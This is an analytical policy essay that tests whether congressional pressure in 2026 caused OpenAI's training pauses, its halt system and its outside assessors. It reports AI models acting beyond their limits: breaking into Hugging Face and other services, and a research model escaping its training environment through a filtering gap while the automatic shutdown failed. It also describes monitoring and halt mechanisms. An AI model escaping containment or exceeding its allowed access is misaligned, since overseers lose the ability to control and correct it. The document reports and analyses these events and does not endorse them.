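On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed the training of its newest models. It wrote that the slowdown had included a two-week pause in some training. If the pause had ended by August 18, it began no later than August 4, six days before Bernie Sanders sent a letter threatening Senate action. Readers could still easily conclude that the threat had worked, because the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentioned it alongside the slowdown.

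Congress caused a change only if the company would otherwise have acted differently, or later. Frontier AI has too few developers for the statistical comparisons that economists made in other industries, but an invented example can illustrate the problem. Suppose a company whose model breaks into another firm would pause training 80% of the time without pressure from Congress, and 90% of the time with it. If pressure never prevents a pause, Congress made the difference in only one in nine of the pauses that happen under pressure (10 out of every 90). So when a company already has a strong reason to act, a pause under pressure is weak evidence that the pressure worked. By contrast, the House letter clearly caused OpenAI's written reply, because OpenAI would not have answered the letter's 23 numbered questions if nobody had sent them.

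### Five tests

**Did the change follow the pressure?** A letter can't have caused a change that the company decided on before the letter was sent. The relevant date is when the company decided to act, which may be weeks before it told the public. A change that came after a letter is much weaker evidence, because almost any change at an AI company in August and September 2026 followed pressure from someone. A company can also act because it expects pressure. OpenAI could guess in July how Congress would react to the Hugging Face breach, so fear of Congress could still have prompted a change it made before a particular letter.

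**Does the change match what members asked for?** A match on an unusual detail is strong evidence that Congress caused the change. If members had written to OpenAI asking for a shutdown within 60 seconds and OpenAI had promised that, the letter would be the obvious explanation. A match on a general request, such as "stronger safeguards", is weaker evidence because the company may have been planning them anyway. Before a letter goes out, an aide should list what the company has already announced so that the office doesn't later take credit for it.

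**What reason did the company give?** Companies have a motive to leave Congress out when they explain a change, since admitting that a threat worked invites more threats. Internal emails and board minutes from the time of the change are better evidence than a blog post. A public explanation is more believable when it is embarrassing. For example, on August 18 OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, an admission that could hurt the company in court.

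**Did companies that Congress did not press make the same change?** If they did, the pressure probably wasn't necessary. This test is hard to apply to 2026 because Sanders wrote to three companies that had all disclosed incidents, so the effect of his letter is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents. Google received neither his letter nor the House letters of August 10, but the bills before Congress would cover it too. It is often more useful to ask whether companies under the same pressure responded in the same way.

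**Did the change last after Congress lost interest?** If a company drops a safeguard once Congress loses interest, the pressure was probably keeping it in place. If the safeguard survives, the company may have had its own reasons for it, or someone else may be enforcing it, as retailers did with video game ratings. This test is more useful for judging whether a change was worth having than for identifying who caused it. As of December 2026, it is too early to use the test properly because Congress is still paying attention.

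### What OpenAI changed, and when

#### The Astra delay

OpenAI's slowdown was public before Sanders or the House members wrote. On August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day, three days before the letters. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

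Anthropic had also held back a model because of its hacking ability. In June it released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, and an executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative." Two competitors had been cautious about the same danger before the August letters, which suggests that the models' abilities were the main reason.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that restricting these tools would also prevent some legitimate security work.

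#### The pause announced on August 18

The second change was that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible capabilities, and said that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. It did not mention Congress. Immediately after the breach, it had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

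OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, and the letters may have prolonged the pause by showing the company that Congress was watching. But Anthropic received letters from Sanders and the House members on the same day as OpenAI and did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. If the letters were the main cause, it is hard to see why only OpenAI paused.

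#### The pause of September 20 to October 1

This pause began nearly six weeks after the letters, but on the same day that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

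OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives the model's internet access as the reason for the pause. The company's response fits that explanation, because it did more than it needed to if it only wanted to satisfy senators. It suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models, and it abandoned the model that had escaped, planning to train a new one from scratch.

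Some of the fixes outlasted the pause. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving this work into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack them. Those models found new routes to the internet and ways to break out of hardened virtual machines.

#### The central halt system

OpenAI announced its halt system, Control Room, on November 9. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every job in which a model produces output on OpenAI's research infrastructure, and it stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop the models if it fails.

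The 35 seconds run from the decision, human or automated, to stop the job, so they do not include the time needed to notice a problem. In the September escape, an immediate decision after the alert would have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. The system therefore addresses the part of the response that failed in September. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) made the same connection, citing an alert that had not led to the expected stop.

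The evidence that Congress caused the change is slightly stronger for OpenAI's shutdown plan than for the pauses. OpenAI had told House members about the plan, so abandoning it would have been awkward. But the plan was already public by then, and the members had asked only for "guardrails." The bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, which would require a "kill switch," matches the plan more closely.

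#### The embedded assessors

Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now" on November 25, as Mills reported. METR had been working inside Anthropic under the new arrangement since October, and OpenAI had announced its four assessors on November 16. Kelly's call can't have led to these arrangements, though he may have wanted examiners with more power.

Earlier congressional pressure is a more plausible cause. In early September, Casar and Richard Blumenthal questioned the limits on OpenAI's outside investigators, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access. The timing and subject fit, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar promise that month, and Jacob Coxon's resignation had just made safety national news.

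The table applies the tests to all five changes.

| Change | Followed the August 10 letters? | Matched a request? | Company's stated reason | What other companies did | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra delay, announced August 7 | No | Loosely; Sanders wanted all AI development paused | Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities | Anthropic had already released a more cautious version of Mythos | Ended with Astra's release on September 3, with limits on cyber tools |
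| Pause in some reinforcement learning, announced August 18 | Probably not; it seems to have begun by August 4 | Partly | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's capabilities | Anthropic, under similar pressure, said it needed no pause | The pause ended; OpenAI kept expanding its monitoring |
| Pause of September 20 to October 1 | Yes | Partly; it was much shorter and narrower than Sanders wanted | A research model had reached the internet | No known equivalent | The pause ended; training moved offline |
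| Central halt system, announced November 9 | Yes | Loosely; House members asked for guardrails | More powerful models carry bigger risks | No known equivalent | Too early to tell |
| Embedded assessors, at OpenAI from November 16 | Yes, but they came before Kelly's call | Partly; Casar wanted public logs and less restricted investigators | Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety | Anthropic started a month before OpenAI | Too early to tell; some of OpenAI's assignments last only weeks or months |

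### Other causes

Without passing a law, Congress could force a company to testify or hand over documents, but in 2026 no committee forced a frontier developer to do either over these incidents. Several other actors could do more than Congress could without a law.

| Source of pressure | What it could force that Congress could not |
|---|---|
| The incidents | A choice between fixing a known flaw and running the same risk again, though with no legal force |
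| Staff | A delay, if enough researchers refused to work on a model or resigned |
| Commerce Department | The loss of foreign customers within days, through export controls |
| States | In California, compliance with a company's own published framework, backed by penalties |
| Courts | Damages, or an order to change unlawful conduct |
| European Commission | The restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model from the EU market, and fines |

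The incidents explain the changes better than any other cause. They came before every change in the table, OpenAI cited one of them as a reason for both of its training pauses, and the fixes addressed the weaknesses they had exposed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's models had also broken into four services besides Hugging Face. After that, any company would have had to examine its test environments, even if it cared only about avoiding lawsuits. But the incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic had incidents too and did not pause.

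Staff pressure probably mattered too, particularly in September. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On September 28 OpenAI postponed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Researchers can see a model's test results before its release, while senators usually learn about them afterwards. But executives don't always listen to researchers, as when they ignored warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

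In June, a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave OpenAI a good reason to avoid similar treatment. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, in the same week that officials were briefing companies on their new system for reviewing models. The executive branch is therefore a better explanation for the delay than Congress, although OpenAI's own framework is better still. Some members of Congress were criticizing the administration's approach at the time. On August 4, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed it to explain its "unpredictable oversight" of new models, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

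State law gives OpenAI another reason to follow its own rules. If California considered the Preparedness Framework binding, OpenAI could have faced a penalty for continuing with Astra in violation of it. It isn't clear that the state would consider it binding. In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it met the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that went beyond current legal requirements. The May document is a clear example of law changing what a company publishes, and it appeared more than two months before the August letters.

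The European Commission gained its strongest powers on August 2, five days before OpenAI announced the Astra delay. As Constantin pointed out, it has been able to order a general-purpose model off the EU market since then. The EU's AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. On timing alone, the Commission is more likely than Sanders to have caused the delay, but OpenAI did not mention the EU in either of its August announcements. The Commission's powers are also more likely to affect how OpenAI releases models in Europe than whether it pauses training in the US.

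Legal pressure gave companies several incentives. The state investigations into the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its security and to say little about what had gone wrong. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company that fears such a lawsuit has a reason to pause alone and to attribute the pause to its own problems, which makes its public explanation harder to trust.

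Online commenters quoted in a Chinese business report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), suspected that OpenAI had commercial motives, and that the safety pause might be marketing or a cover for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders could not tell whether they were right. Investors were reportedly disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, and in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing some training might therefore have been less of a sacrifice than it looked.

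The cost of the new safeguards counts against the theory that OpenAI added them for good publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI estimated its expanded monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored, and that the company did not plan to charge customers for this.

### The case that Congress mattered

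Congress probably had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed than on whether it paused. Casar had given OpenAI until September 15 to say how often its models had acted outside their limits. The day after the deadline, the company published its misalignment reports, which addressed the same subject but did not give the number.

This could have had a larger indirect effect. Later that month OpenAI used the same series of reports to disclose the September 20 escape, including the failed shutdown. Without a public reporting system, it might have fixed the problem quietly, and nobody outside the company would have known to ask for a better way to stop its models. The least certain step is whether Casar's deadline prompted the reports. OpenAI had already promised on August 18 to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and share more of what it learned, and it may have been preparing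 the other reports before he set it.

Fear of a future law could also have influenced OpenAI, even without any letters. Warner's July bill preceded the August letters. By September OpenAI was supporting national rules and four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to "enact safety and security requirements." A company that expects a law on outside assessment can help shape it by showing lawmakers a form of assessment it already uses. OpenAI's outside assessors fit this explanation well, although California's bills may have been as important as anything in Congress.

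The midterm elections add little support to this view. OpenAI announced Control Room, its assessors and its wider approach to risk between November 9 and 18, within about two weeks of Democrats winning both chambers. But it can't have built all of this in two weeks, and Altman had promised the assessors in September. At most, the election affected when OpenAI publicized the work.

### The case that it did not

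OpenAI mostly did what its incidents and its own framework required, and refused specific requests from members of Congress, such as to release its logs publicly. The August slowdowns, which members could most easily claim credit for, had begun before they wrote.

The threat of a law was also weak, and it grew weaker when the Senate talks stalled in late September. If OpenAI had been acting mainly to prevent a law, it should have eased off in October. Instead it strengthened its offline training environments and later introduced the halt system. Someone who thinks Congress mattered could reply that OpenAI expected Democrats to win in November, but the theory that Congress caused the change would then be very hard to disprove, because it could explain almost anything OpenAI did.

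Google and xAI received no August letter, but they made similar promises when the White House asked. Both signed the September 29 accord, which calls for an external auditor. This suggests that companies did not need pressure from Congress to accept some form of outside review, though the accord calls for much less than the access METR received at Anthropic.

The argument that Congress didn't cause the change is stronger for the pauses than for the use of outside assessors. An escaped model gives a company an obvious reason to stop and repair its test environment, but a less obvious reason to let outsiders in and allow them to publish what they find. A company usually does that only if it cares what someone outside thinks, and Congress was one of several audiences OpenAI and Anthropic had to convince.

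### Grading the claims

In the table below, "well supported" means that the evidence favors Congress over the other explanations. "Plausible" means that Congress could have contributed, but another cause explains the change at least as well. "Unsupported" means that the evidence points to another cause, though this doesn't prove that Congress had no effect. The last row gives an example of a strong claim.

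| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress caused the Astra delay | Unsupported | OpenAI announced it before the letters, and its framework required it |
| Congress caused the pause announced on August 18 | Unsupported | The pause probably began before the letters, and Anthropic did not pause |
| Congress caused the pause of September 20 to October 1 | Unsupported | It began on the day a model escaped |
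| Congress caused the central halt system | Plausible | OpenAI had described the plan to House members, but the September failure is a better explanation |
| Congress caused the embedded assessors | Plausible for the pressure of early September; unsupported for Kelly's call | Members had criticized the limits on investigators before Altman's promise, but staff and the public were also pressing the companies |
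| Congress caused the written replies of August 24 and 31 | Well supported | The companies were answering numbered questions from House members |

A committee could improve on these grades in 2027 by asking for OpenAI's internal documents. Company records should show when the August pause began and who approved it. Emails and board papers from September would show whether executives discussed a possible law, the Commerce Department or their own researchers when they decided to admit assessors. If someone warned in a memo that Congress would require outside examiners unless the company acted first, the claim that Congress influenced that decision would become well supported. If executives discussed only the escapes and the staff, members should stop making that claim.
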